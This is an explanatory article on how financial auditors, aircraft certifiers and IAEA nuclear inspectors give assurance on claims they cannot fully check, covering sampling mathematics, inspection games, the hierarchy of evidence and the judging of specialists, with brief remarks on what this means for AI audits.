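# How auditors, safety certifiers and nuclear inspectors handle claims they cannot fully check, and what this means for AI audits

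## What does a verifier promise, and why is it less than certainty?

In third-party verification, a person or body called the verifier checks an organisation's claim for the benefit of people who have no practical way to check it themselves. The verifier's stated conclusion, which is meant to raise outsiders' confidence in the claim, is called assurance. Accountants audit company accounts, aviation authorities examine an aircraft's design before airlines may fly it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states keep their declared nuclear material out of weapons. A small but growing industry now offers similar checks on artificial intelligence systems.

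Outsiders tend to hear that conclusion as "this is true", but the verifier means something closer to "we did a certain amount of work, to a known standard, and it supports this". The difference is deliberate, and accountants have spent decades working out how to express it.

### Who is involved, and in what

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards for use in more than 130 jurisdictions. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for checking anything other than historical accounts, such as a sustainability report or a company's statement that it has obeyed a law. The standard distinguishes five roles. A responsible party is accountable for the thing being measured. A measurer or evaluator, often the same party, measures it against a benchmark and reports the result. A practitioner (the verifier) checks the result, intended users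 rely on the practitioner's report, and an engaging party commissions the work and normally pays for it. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party, as ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, notes in its guidance, so a check that a company commissions only for its own use counts as advice.

At the oil company Shell, for example, the directors prepare the accounts, the audit firm EY has been checking them, and investors and lenders rely on them. Shell pays the auditor, and its board chooses the firm that shareholders vote on. According to Shell's *Outcome of audit tender process* (2026), a board committee ran a competitive tender, and the board then approved PwC to replace EY for the 2027 financial year.

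Each engagement also has four parts: a claim, criteria to judge it by, evidence, and a conclusion. In EY's audit report on Shell's 2023 accounts, the claim is that the accounts give a true and fair view of the company's affairs. The criteria are international accounting standards and British company law, and the conclusion is EY's opinion that the accounts meet them.

Criteria are easy to overlook because in accounting they already exist. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that AI mostly lacks them. Nobody can audit the claim that a hiring system "is fair". An auditor can check whether its selection rates for different groups stay within a stated tolerance, but somebody has to choose the measure and the tolerance first, and no recognised body has done so for most technical claims about AI. This warning about what the accountants' framework lacks is somewhat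 more credible because Brown works at an AI auditing firm and would like regulators to adopt that framework.

Some of the evidence will be attestation: a statement by the party under examination, or by an outside expert, on which the verifier relies without establishing it directly. (Accountants also speak of an "attestation engagement", which is a wider idea. It covers any job in which someone else does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result. In a "direct engagement" the practitioner does the measuring too.)

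Financial audit, aircraft certification and nuclear inspection fill these roles differently. The aviation row describes the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new designs.

| | Claimant | Verifier | Payer | Main method | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Company directors | Private audit firm | The company | Testing selected records, confirming balances with outsiders | Critical opinion, refusal to give one, resignation |
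| Aircraft certification | Manufacturer | FAA, partly through approved employees of the manufacturer | The public for FAA staff; the manufacturer for its own employees | Analysis, ground and flight tests | Refusing or withdrawing the certificate |
| Nuclear inspection | A state | IAEA | Member states together | Comparing declared material with measurements, seals and cameras | Report to the UN Security Council |

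The payer column matters because of capture, which is when a verifier serves the party it checks. Money is the obvious cause, but career prospects, friendship and a shared way of seeing things can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Professions try to prevent capture with rules about independence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its basic standard, *AS 1000* (2024), requires auditors to be independent in appearance as well as in fact. The test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would think them capable of impartial judgement.

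Other rules require audit partners to leave a client after a set number of years. According to Shell's *Due to EY non-compliance with audit partner rotation rules* (2025), EY told the company that it had broken the US version of these independence rules for 2023 and 2024, and it issued new US audit opinions for both years. The new opinions were still clean, and the accounts did not change. But a reader of the original opinions had no way of knowing about the breach.

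### How strong the promise is

Reasonable assurance is the strongest conclusion verifiers ordinarily offer. The PCAOB describes it as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The verifier states a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly presented.

Limited assurance is weaker, and its wording is negative. The verifier reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. They examine fewer items and may rely on questioning staff and reviewing broad trends, with little or no evidence from outside the company. The IAASB allows the level of assurance to range from slightly more than "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance, so the report must include a summary of the work. Readers need that summary to judge how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

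Neither level comes with a number, although the IAASB does split the risk of a wrong conclusion into parts. Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. Textbooks multiply them. With invented figures of 50%, 20% and 30%, the chance that a serious error both occurs and slips past everyone is

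0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%.

The auditor can change only detection risk. If managers cause an error themselves, they can override the company's checks, so control risk rises to 100%. To keep the overall risk at 3%, the auditor can then miss only 6% of such errors instead of 30%, even though the managers are trying to hide them. Auditors don't calculate this precisely (the IAASB treats these risks as a matter of judgement), but the example shows why fraud by senior managers is a much bigger problem for them than a clerk's carelessness.

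The promise also has a size limit, called materiality, which is the size at which an error would change the decisions of people who rely on the claim. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010, since renumbered AS 2105) cites the US Supreme Court's holding that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have thought that it significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Auditors express materiality as a sum of money. For 2023 EY set planning materiality for Shell at $2.0 billion, up from $1.2 billion the year before, and used a stricter figure of $1.5 billion in its testing as a margin of safety. EY could therefore properly call Shell's accounts true and fair even if they contained an error of several hundred million dollars. But a small sum can still matter for other reasons, for example if it came from fraud by the chief executive.

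### Five obstacles to checking everything

Verifiers could promise more if they could check more. Cost is one of the things that limit them, and the most familiar obstacle is the number of items. At Shell, the parts of the business where EY carried out a full-scope audit accounted for 11% of adjusted earnings in 2023, and various narrower procedures covered the rest. No user of the accounts would pay for EY to inspect every cargo and invoice, and the accounts would be years old by the time it finished.

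Auditors sometimes also lack the expertise to check a claim, and more hours would not fix that. The value of an oil field, for example, depends on the price of oil decades from now, which accountants have no special ability to judge. When it audited Shell, EY brought in oil and gas valuation specialists to assess the company's price assumptions and climate specialists to look at its forecasts of carbon costs. An auditor who uses specialists still has to decide whether to believe them.

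Concealment by the party under examination is worse than either, since the evidence itself becomes suspect. The IAASB's fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), warns that procedures good at finding mistakes may fail against deception, and that managers can often manipulate the records an auditor reads. *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*, an IAASB discussion paper on what the public expects of auditors, mentions the German payments company Wirecard, which filed for insolvency in 2020 after admitting that about $2.6 billion of assets on its balance sheet probably did not exist.

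Sometimes the verifier knows where to look but cannot get in. In 1993 North Korea refused IAEA inspectors access to two sites that the agency suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. An honest verifier can at least report that access was refused. Under IAASB rules, a practitioner who cannot obtain evidence that might matter must qualify their conclusion ("except for" the part they could not examine) or decline to give one, and in some cases resign.

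The last obstacle is that some failures are too rare or too far in the future to observe, even with unlimited money and a perfectly open client. An aircraft's critical systems have to be so reliable that testers would not see one fail in any affordable test programme. Auditors face the same problem when they assess whether a company will survive. EY found no material uncertainty about Shell's ability to keep going until the end of March 2025, but added that this was "not a guarantee", because nobody can predict all future events.

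### Why outsiders cannot grade the work

In most markets buyers punish bad work because they notice it, as a diner notices cold soup. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that if a mechanic replaces good brake shoes, the new ones work exactly as they would have if the old ones had been worn out, so the driver cannot tell that the repair was unnecessary. The same paper also describes how good work can look bad. A wisdom tooth may start to ache even though it was healthy at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist missed something.

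It is hard to judge an audit by what happens afterwards. If a company is sound, its accounts look the same whether the auditor worked for months or barely checked them. If it collapses a year after a clean opinion, the auditor may have been negligent, or may have done everything the standards require and been unlucky or deceived. Most people who rely on an audit also don't order it, whereas a driver who needs car repairs chooses the garage and has an interest in good brakes. A verifier's reputation therefore rests on weak evidence, mainly the absence of scandal, unless someone repeats the work.

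Most outsiders do not know what an audit promises. In 1974 Carl Liggio, a lawyer for an accounting firm, coined the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what auditors and the users of accounts think an audit should deliver. For *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries. Only 34% picked the correct description of an auditor's job from four options, and in Britain 25% did, no better than chance. The question was picky, since one wrong answer differed from the right one mainly in having the auditor "verify" the absence of material mistakes rather than give an opinion. But that is the distinction between certainty and reasonable assurance, and other answers also suggest that many people expect too much of audits. Some 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors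 did their job properly, and 35% expected auditors always to detect and report any fraud.

ACCA divides the expectation gap into three parts and rejects public ignorance as an excuse for it. People misunderstand what auditors do (the knowledge gap), auditors fall short of their own standards (the performance gap), and people want more than the standards demand (the evolution gap). Educating the public would not fix the performance gap. People who understand audits do seem to expect less of them. Among survey respondents who knew what an auditor does, 46% accepted that even material fraud will sometimes escape detection, compared with 18% of those who thought that auditors verify the accuracy of the accounts. The survey cannot show whether knowledge caused the lower expectations.

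The IAASB's new fraud standard is partly a response to this pressure, and it applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB fact sheet *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) explains that the standard now puts the auditor's duties first, separate from the passage on what an audit cannot do, and that those limits do not excuse weak evidence. Auditors must also step back before finishing and ask whether they have enough evidence about fraud. But they promise no more than before, and the standard still warns of an "unavoidable risk" that a properly conducted audit will miss a material misstatement.

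### Three ways to be wrong

A verifier can do its job well and still approve a false claim, so investigators have to ask whether it missed the relevant fact, failed to understand it, or knew it and did not say so. People have asked this about Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001, and about the FAA, which certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed.

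The right fix depends on why the verifier failed to report a problem. A verifier who did not see the evidence needs better access or a larger sample. One who had the document but missed its meaning needs specialists or more time. Neither remedy helps if the verifier knew about the problem and kept quiet. In that case, the things to examine are the verifier's fees, career interests and friendships, and any rule that barred the verifier from speaking.

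In practice the categories overlap. A verifier who doesn't want to upset a client can avoid asking a question and later say, truthfully, that they never saw the answer. Working papers are the best defence against this. The IAASB standard requires the practitioner to keep a file from which an experienced colleague with no connection to the job could understand the work and its main judgements. If evidence contradicts the final conclusion on a significant matter, the file must show how the practitioner dealt with it, and nobody may discard any part of the file before the retention period ends. If the file contains the contradictory evidence and a weak response to it, the practitioner cannot claim not to have seen the evidence. Investigators still have to work out whether the response was weak because the auditor lacked the necessary skill.

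## How can checking a sample support a statement about the whole?

When there are too many items to examine, auditors and nuclear inspectors check some of them and draw a conclusion about all of them. A clean sample supports the claim that if the whole contained an error of a certain size, the check would probably have found it, but it does not prove that the rest is clean. Nuclear inspectors use the term detection probability for the chance that a planned check finds a violation of a given size if there is one. Auditors use detection risk, the chance that a check misses such an error. A check with a 90% detection probability has a detection risk of 10%.

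### How much the sample has to prove

Auditors start by deciding how much detection risk they can accept. To do so, they fix the product of inherent, control and detection risk, which accountants call audit risk, and work backwards. Suppose they will accept an audit risk of 5%. They set inherent risk at its maximum of 1.0, and they think the company's own controls would stop a serious error half the time. Then

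detection risk = 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.10, or 10%.

The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, includes this case in a table and splits detection risk between two checks. Auditors usually compare the accounts with past trends and other figures before looking at individual items. If that comparison would miss the error 30% of the time, the sample can be allowed to miss it 33% of the time, because 0.30 × 0.33 is about 0.10. If the comparison would miss the error only 10% of the time, the auditor has already reached the 5% target and may not need a sample.

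Auditors judge these factors rather than measure them, and the PCAOB warns against treating the model as a complete mathematical formula. If the controls in the example are actually useless, the real audit risk is 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.10 = 10%, twice the 5% the auditor intended. The 5% target is also only a convention. *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common rule of thumb and reports that auditing standards generally require "low" or "acceptable" risk without setting a threshold.

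The multiplication is correct only if each factor is the chance of missing an error that has already got past the earlier defences. A finance director who invents sales to get past the controls will probably also have a good explanation ready for the odd-looking trend. An auditor who rates each defence by how well it catches ordinary mistakes will therefore multiply numbers that are too small.

### Sampling dollars

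Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $40 million, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of up to $2 million. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor treats the balance as 40 million separate dollars and selects some of them. For 95% confidence, the sample size is

40/2 × 3.0 = 60 dollars.

The 3.0 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, where 0.05 is the 5% risk that the auditor accepts. The auditor lists the invoices, keeps a running total, picks a random starting point and takes every 666,667th dollar. The auditor can't check a dollar on its own, so they examine the whole invoice it belongs to, for example by asking the customer whether the debt is real. A $1 million invoice is certain to be picked because it is larger than the gap between selected dollars, while a $10,000 invoice has a 1.5% chance.

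If $2 million of the balance is fictitious, 5% of the dollars are fake, so each selected dollar has a 95% chance of being real. The chance that all 60 are real, and the overstatement goes undetected, is about 0.95^60, or 4.6%.

The number of invoices hardly affects the sample size. A $40 billion balance with a tolerance of $2 billion also needs a sample of 60 dollars, because a $2 billion error would still make 5% of the dollars fake. This surprises people who expect a good sample to be a fixed share of the whole.

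The 4.6% is the chance of a clean sample if the balance is wrong. Readers of the accounts want to know how likely the balance is to be wrong after a clean sample. If one in ten such balances is overstated by $2 million, a clean sample brings the chance down to about 0.5%. If nine in ten are overstated, it is still 29%. The auditor's view of the company before the test therefore matters even when the sampling is done perfectly.

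If the sample contains errors, the auditor has to scale them up to the whole population. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor checks 50 items out of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. The projected error is $60,000, and the true figure could be higher because the sample may have contained proportionally less error than the rest.

### What audit firms do in practice

Auditors use monetary-unit sampling in practice. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of the Big Four and two other international firms and found that it was the dominant way to sample monetary amounts. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use, still includes example documentation for it.

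The firms' confidence levels for tests of account balances ranged from 30% to 96%, and most samples had between 10 and 100 items. One firm accepted 30% when it judged inherent and control risk to be low and its comparisons with other figures to be effective. In the $40 million example, 30% confidence requires checking only seven dollars, since 0.95^7 is about 0.70. The auditor's judgement about the company then replaces the other 53 of the 60 checks, and nobody measures that part of the model.

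Public auditors also test less when they trust the control systems. Under European Union guidance on EUR-Lex, auditors of EU spending should use at least 90% confidence where control systems have low reliability, but may use 60% where reliability is high. In one case in the European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model*, testing has to provide only 45% confidence towards an overall target of 95%. This is acceptable in principle, since ignoring good controls would be wasteful. But a reader who sees "95%" may think the auditor took a much larger sample than they did.

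Firms also differ in how they treat the errors they find. One firm in the survey by Christensen and colleagues forbids its staff to dismiss an error as a one-off, while another lets the audit team do so without consulting anyone else. One respondent said teams sometimes fail to extrapolate an error to everything being audited because it looks small in the sample.

The survey relied on the firms' own experts to describe their policies, so it cannot show how well audit teams follow them. Durney, Elder and Glover studied real audits in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, and their findings are more reassuring. In audits after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US audit rules, they found larger samples, fewer and smaller accounting errors, and better evaluation of those errors than earlier research had. They think criticisms of audit sampling may not be a serious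 concern in most cases. But their data cannot settle the matter because they include only the errors that auditors noticed.

### Sampling plutonium

Nuclear inspectors look for a fixed amount of missing material, however large the site is. The IAEA calls this a significant quantity, which is roughly the smallest amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg.

Suppose a store has 200 containers and the state declares that each holds 1 kg of plutonium. The simplest way to steal 8 kg is to empty eight containers and leave the records unchanged. If inspectors check n of the N containers at random, each empty one escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all d empty ones escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectors set this equal to β, the chance of failure that they will accept, and solve for n:

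n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

For 90% detection, β is 0.1, so n = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)), or about 50 containers.

The IAEA (1982) gave this formula in a technical manual and explained that it errs on the side of checking too many items. The approximation ignores the fact that each sound container inspectors check makes the next one slightly more likely to be empty. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that the exact calculation reduces the sample by at most three items in any case relevant to nuclear inspection.

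Unlike in the audit, the number of checks needed here depends heavily on the size of the whole. A store of 2,000 containers would need about 500 checks, because the same eight empty containers would be hidden among ten times as many. An auditor's tolerance usually grows with the size of the company, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't depend on the size of the store.

The state could also take 40 g from each of the 200 containers, which again adds up to 8 kg. Any container the inspectors picked would then be short, but a crude test that only shows whether a container holds plutonium would pass all of them. Inspectors need a measurement precise enough to detect a 4% shortfall.

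Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, describe the agency's rule for such measurements. Inspectors flag an item if the result is more than three standard deviations of measurement error below the declared value. If the instrument's standard error is 15%, they would flag a skimmed container about once in 450 measurements, hardly more often than an untouched one, which they would flag once in 740. With a 1% standard error, they would flag the skimmed container 85% of the time, so three measurements would almost certainly reveal the theft.

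Inspectors combine many quick, crude checks to catch large thefts with a few slow, precise measurements to catch small ones. In an example in the IAEA manual, 360 containers hold 0.375 kg of plutonium each, and inspectors need 48 crude checks and three precise measurements to meet a target of 95% detection.

### How well the inspectors' assumptions hold

A state could take nuclear material by emptying a few containers, removing a little from many, or doing something in between. Inspectors calculate the probability of detecting a range of such thefts and report the lowest figure. But this calculation normally covers one group of similar items at a time, and a state could take material from several groups.

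According to the IAEA manual, splitting a theft across groups does not help the thief if inspectors use the formula in every group and the thief falsifies items by large amounts. In the manual's three examples of a theft spread over seven groups, the chance of escaping detection stays between 4.3% and 4.9%, just below the planned 5%.

Bevill and colleagues also considered small falsifications, using an imaginary uranium enrichment plant with realistic figures. The thief's best plan there was to take almost all the uranium-235 from one of 500 enriched cylinders, plus some depleted uranium. Inspectors would detect this only 11.2% of the time. Part of the reason is that they measure only 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so a thief who empties just one has a good chance of escaping detection anyway. Still, the lowest detection probability for any one group can overstate the whole site's protection.

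The formula also assumes that all the items in a group are equally full. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines this assumption, which matters because a thief would pick the fullest containers. If a few of the 200 containers held 2 kg, the thief would need to empty only four of them, and inspectors would need 88 checks instead of about 50.

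Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation*, tested other assumptions by simulating inspections. Their simulation matched the IAEA's calculations when it used the same assumptions. They then dropped the assumption that a thief takes the same amount from each falsified item, and replaced the usual bell curve for measurement error with other distributions. They based one of these on realistic data, which they collected by measuring reactor fuel elements with a detector while removing plates from them. The results suggested "significant complexity" in how well measurements detect partial thefts. A quoted detection probability is therefore more trustworthy for emptied containers than for partly emptied ones.

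### When the other side expects the check

A cheat who can guess which containers the inspectors will open will empty the others. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that deals with this problem. The field extends statistical testing to cases where the inspected party has its own strategy.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. The inspected party gains something if it cheats and gets away with it, loses something if inspectors catch it, and gets zero if it obeys the rules. If inspectors catch it with probability P, cheating is worth (1 − P) × gain − P × loss on average. Cheating therefore pays unless

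P > gain / (gain + loss).

If the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need a detection probability above 50% to deter cheating. A 90% detection probability deters anyone whose gain is less than nine times the loss. The 11.2% detection probability at the imaginary enrichment plant would deter only a state that stood to lose at least about eight times as much as it could gain.

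Raising the penalty does not necessarily make up for inspecting less, because inspectors also respond to incentives. Spengler recounts that the political scientist George Tsebelis showed that a harsher penalty may not reduce crime if the inspection rate depends on the offence rate. Inspectors relax when they expect fewer violations, which makes violations attractive again. An inspector can avoid this by committing to a level of effort in advance and announcing it, which game theorists call inspector leadership.

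An inspector should commit to the odds of a visit but keep the dates secret. Suppose an inspector has one visit to make in two months, the other side can see whether it has taken place, and the penalty for cheating equals the gain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of this game, and in this case the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of only one third. Cheating at once and waiting are then equally attractive. Choosing the month by a fair coin toss would make waiting more attractive, because the other side could cheat safely in the second month if the visit came in the first. When the inspector can commit to odds set this way, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain, but it can still cheat safely once the last one is over.

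Real inspections are less random than this. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the rate of checks was close to the theoretical optimum. He suggested that the shortfall arose partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

### Three conditions for a sample to work

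A sample supports a conclusion about the whole only if the verifier has a complete list to choose from, the party being checked cannot predict which items will be chosen, and each check is conclusive. A larger sample does not make up for failing any of these conditions.

The calculations above don't cover items that are missing from the list. As the PCAOB points out, an auditor who samples recorded debts will never find an unrecorded one. To find missing items, the auditor has to sample from a different source. Payments made after the year's end can reveal bills that the company left out of its accounts, and shipping documents can reveal unrecorded sales. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with material that a state never declared, and they have to look for it by other methods.

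All six audit firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues allowed "haphazard" selection in tests of account balances, in which the auditor picks items without a deliberate pattern or random numbers. Three of them did not require a larger sample to compensate. Auditing standards permit this, but people are bad at choosing randomly, and a client who knows the auditor's habits could exploit them. A spreadsheet can select items at random in seconds.

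The check of each item is harder to get right. An auditor may examine a false document without recognising that it is false, and examining every document would not solve this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from audits of how companies protect personal data. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises 80% of the faulty ones inspected, so the chance of catching a particular fault is 8/20 × 0.8 = 32%. Over three annual audits, the chance rises to 69%, provided that the auditor chooses the controls afresh each year and has a new 80% chance of recognising the fault each time it is inspected. If the auditor lacks the expertise to recognise the fault, the chance is zero however many audits there are.

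## What does an auditor do when only the client or a specialist knows the answer?

Auditors need evidence about each item they choose to check, and the client usually holds most of it. Auditing standards therefore rank evidence by its source. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain themselves is more reliable than evidence they get through someone else. More evidence of the same type does not make up for poor quality, so fifty screenshots of a bank balance from the finance director are little better than one.

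### From the strongest evidence to the weakest

Auditors start with direct inspection. An auditor who counts the barrels in a warehouse knows that the barrels exist, but not who owns them or what is inside. Anyone who can reach the asset before the auditor arrives can also stage what the auditor sees. In the American "salad oil" scandal of 1963, lenders accepted tanks of vegetable oil as security, and inspectors measured the level in the tanks, but many of the tanks held mostly water with a layer of oil on top.

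When auditors cannot inspect something themselves, such as money in a bank, they ask someone outside the company. In this procedure, called external confirmation, the auditor writes to the bank or customer, which replies directly with the balance. A genuine reply shows whether the outsider agrees with the client's figure. But the client can intercept the request, forge the reply or bribe the person who signs it. In 2003 the Italian dairy group Parmalat collapsed after Bank of America disowned a letter that appeared to confirm an account holding almost €4 billion.

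US rules on confirming information with outside parties have recently become stricter. The PCAOB (2023) replaced its confirmation standard with a new AS 2310, which covers audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to the approval order in the Federal Register, the auditor should choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies. For cash held by others, the auditor must either obtain confirmation or look directly at the outside party's records.

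A related rule covers outside documents that reach the auditor through the client, such as a bank statement that the finance department forwards as a PDF. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out where such electronic information came from and how the company handled it. They must then test whether the company altered it, or test the controls that should prevent alteration. Auditors still don't have to be experts in spotting forgeries, but they must follow up on signs that a document may not be authentic.

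Recalculation is the most certain check, but it proves only that the arithmetic is correct. An auditor can be certain that 5% interest on a $10 million loan is $500,000 without knowing whether the loan exists.

The next source of evidence is the client's internal controls. A company might have one employee order goods, another record their arrival and a third pay the bill, so that nobody can steal money alone. The auditor picks some payments and checks that all three steps took place. If they did, the auditor can trust the company's other records more. But employees can collude, and senior managers can tell all three to ignore the procedure. Standards therefore require auditors to do some direct testing of every significant account, however good the controls look.

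A specialist's opinion is useful when the auditor's other methods cannot settle a question, such as what a patent is worth. It shows that a qualified person reached a certain view from certain data. The client can influence that view by choosing a friendly specialist or by supplying only favorable data.

The weakest evidence is the management representation, a letter in which senior managers state, among other things, that they have given the auditor all relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know of. Managers who are committing fraud will probably sign it anyway. Both the PCAOB's AS 2805 and its international counterpart, ISA 580, require such letters, but neither lets them replace other evidence. The letter still has some value, because a manager who signs it cannot later blame a misunderstanding. A refusal to sign is more informative than a signature. Under ISA 580, an auditor must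 decline to give an opinion if managers will not confirm that they have met their basic responsibilities for the accounts and for supplying information. AI developers give outside evaluators similar written assurances.

The order is only a rough guide. A careful valuation by an independent specialist is better evidence than a confirmation from a customer who is secretly working with the client.

### An insurance reserve with no market price

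Some figures in a company's accounts have no true value that anyone can look up. An insurer, for example, has to set aside a reserve for accidents that have happened but that it has not finished paying for, and some injury claims take ten years to settle.

Suppose an insurer has paid $40 million so far on last year's accidents. In earlier years, it had paid 40% of the eventual cost by this stage. A simple estimate of the total is then

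$40 million / 0.40 = $100 million,

which leaves $60 million to pay. But the company's actuary says that it now settles claims faster, so it has already paid 43% of the total. That brings the estimate down to $93 million and the reserve to $53 million. The three percentage points add $7 million to profit before tax.

Under the PCAOB's AS 2501 and the international standard ISA 540, an auditor can test how the company produced an accounting estimate, develop an independent estimate, or compare the company's estimate with what happens after the year's end. The auditor can also combine these approaches.

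To test the company's estimate, the auditor begins with the data. They trace a sample of the $40 million to bank payments and check claims that arrived after the year's end to find accidents missing from the records. Then they ask whether the method suits this kind of insurance and whether the 43% is reasonable. They can partly check the 43% from the claim files, which should show a shorter gap between report and payment if the company really settles claims faster. The auditor can also compare last year's reserve with what the company has paid since, and should put less trust in an actuary whose reserves have been too low for five years in a row.

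The auditor hires an actuary to make an independent estimate. Suppose the actuary finds that in past years the share paid by this stage varied between 36% and 44%. The reserve could reasonably be anywhere from $51 million to $71 million. The company's $53 million is within that range, so the auditor has no basis for calling it an error, even though their own best guess is $60 million.

If materiality is $5 million, the range is four times as wide. ISA 540 accepts that this can happen, particularly in insurance and banking, but a wide range gives managers a lot of discretion. Under PCAOB rules, the error in an estimate outside the range is only its distance from the nearest reasonable figure. The company could therefore record $46 million, $14 million less than the auditor's best guess, without this error alone reaching $5 million. The auditor's main defence is to look at the estimates together.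 One reserve near the optimistic end of its range may be honest, but if every estimate is near the optimistic end, the managers are probably biased.

Waiting helps only a little here. From payments made in the two months before signing, the auditor can learn something about claims that settle quickly, but almost nothing about claims that will take a decade to settle.

The company could also reduce the reserve without falsifying any number. Suppose claims will eventually cost $100 million, but the claims department has delayed payments and paid only $32 million so far. Anyone who assumes that this is the usual 40% of the total will estimate a total of $80 million and a reserve of $48 million, when $68 million is still to be paid. An auditor's actuary who works from the same payment records may make the same mistake.

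### Judging an expert without being one

Accountants may need to judge whether an actuary is right even though they couldn't do the actuary's job. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a novice facing this kind of problem can look at how the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials they have, whether they have a reason to be biased, and how often they have been right before.

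Auditing standards use much the same clues. When the company supplies the specialist, the PCAOB tells auditors to examine the specialist's qualifications, experience and reputation, and any ties that would let the company influence the result. The auditor then tests the company's data and checks whether the important assumptions fit other evidence and whether the method is appropriate. The more the estimate matters and the more influence the company has over the specialist, the stronger the evidence must be. AS 1210 and ISA 620 set similar requirements for specialists whom auditors hire themselves. For audit periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, the international ethics code for accountants also forbids accountants to use an outside expert who does not meet its requirements for competence, capability and objectivity.

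Much of this work requires no actuarial training. An accountant can notice that the actuary assumed 2% inflation while the company's budget assumed 4%. They can also ask which assumption changes the answer most and concentrate on that one.

A second opinion helps less when the whole field makes the same mistake. Before 2008, the major credit rating agencies gave top ratings to bonds backed by American mortgages, partly because their models treated a nationwide fall in house prices as very unlikely. Another agency's opinion would have added little confidence because it would have rested on similar assumptions. Goldman likewise argues that the number of experts who agree matters less than whether they reached their views independently.

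A track record is also missing in many of the cases where it would be most useful. For example, nobody can yet check a forecast of the oil price in 2050 against the actual price. An auditor who doesn't know the field may also not know what to ask. In the insurance example, the auditor needs to ask whether the claims department has changed how quickly it pays, but may not realise that this matters.

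Auditors may also check only the parts they understand. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous interviewed experienced auditors for *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (2015) and found that the auditors tended to verify the pieces of management's model one by one, instead of asking whether the estimate as a whole was reasonable. An auditor who works this way can document every check and still miss that the estimate is unreasonable.

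### Do auditors check facts or systems?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing in general had increasingly become the "control of control". Auditors had once spent more of their time checking transactions. As companies grew, auditors shifted towards checking the systems meant to prevent errors and fraud in those transactions, and governments then applied the same approach to hospitals, schools and universities.

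Power worried that an organisation can have excellent procedures for a job it does badly. It may also reshape its work to produce the records auditors want, because records are easier to check than the work itself. Outsiders take comfort from the audit, although nobody has looked closely at what they care about.

One reply is that checking systems is often the only sensible way to check a large organisation. A bank may process millions of payments a day, and an auditor can learn more from testing the software that handles them than from examining 60 payments closely. Auditors also still have to test facts for every significant account, and the new US rules on confirmations push them to do more of this.

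This reply works better for financial audit than for the audits of schools and hospitals that Power also had in mind. A bank can confirm a company's cash balance by letter, but no equivalent letter exists for the quality of teaching. Power's argument still applies to accountants in one respect, because a file can contain every document the standards call for even if those documents are worthless.

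### Refusing to sign

Auditors who cannot get the evidence they need give a qualified opinion if the gap affects only part of the accounts, such as uncounted stock in one warehouse. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, they decline to give an opinion, which is called a disclaimer. They give an adverse opinion when they do have the evidence and it shows that the accounts are seriously wrong throughout.

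Auditors can also resign, although this may tell investors less than a disclaimer would. German law allows an auditor to resign only for an important reason, and a dispute with the client over whether to qualify the opinion does not count.

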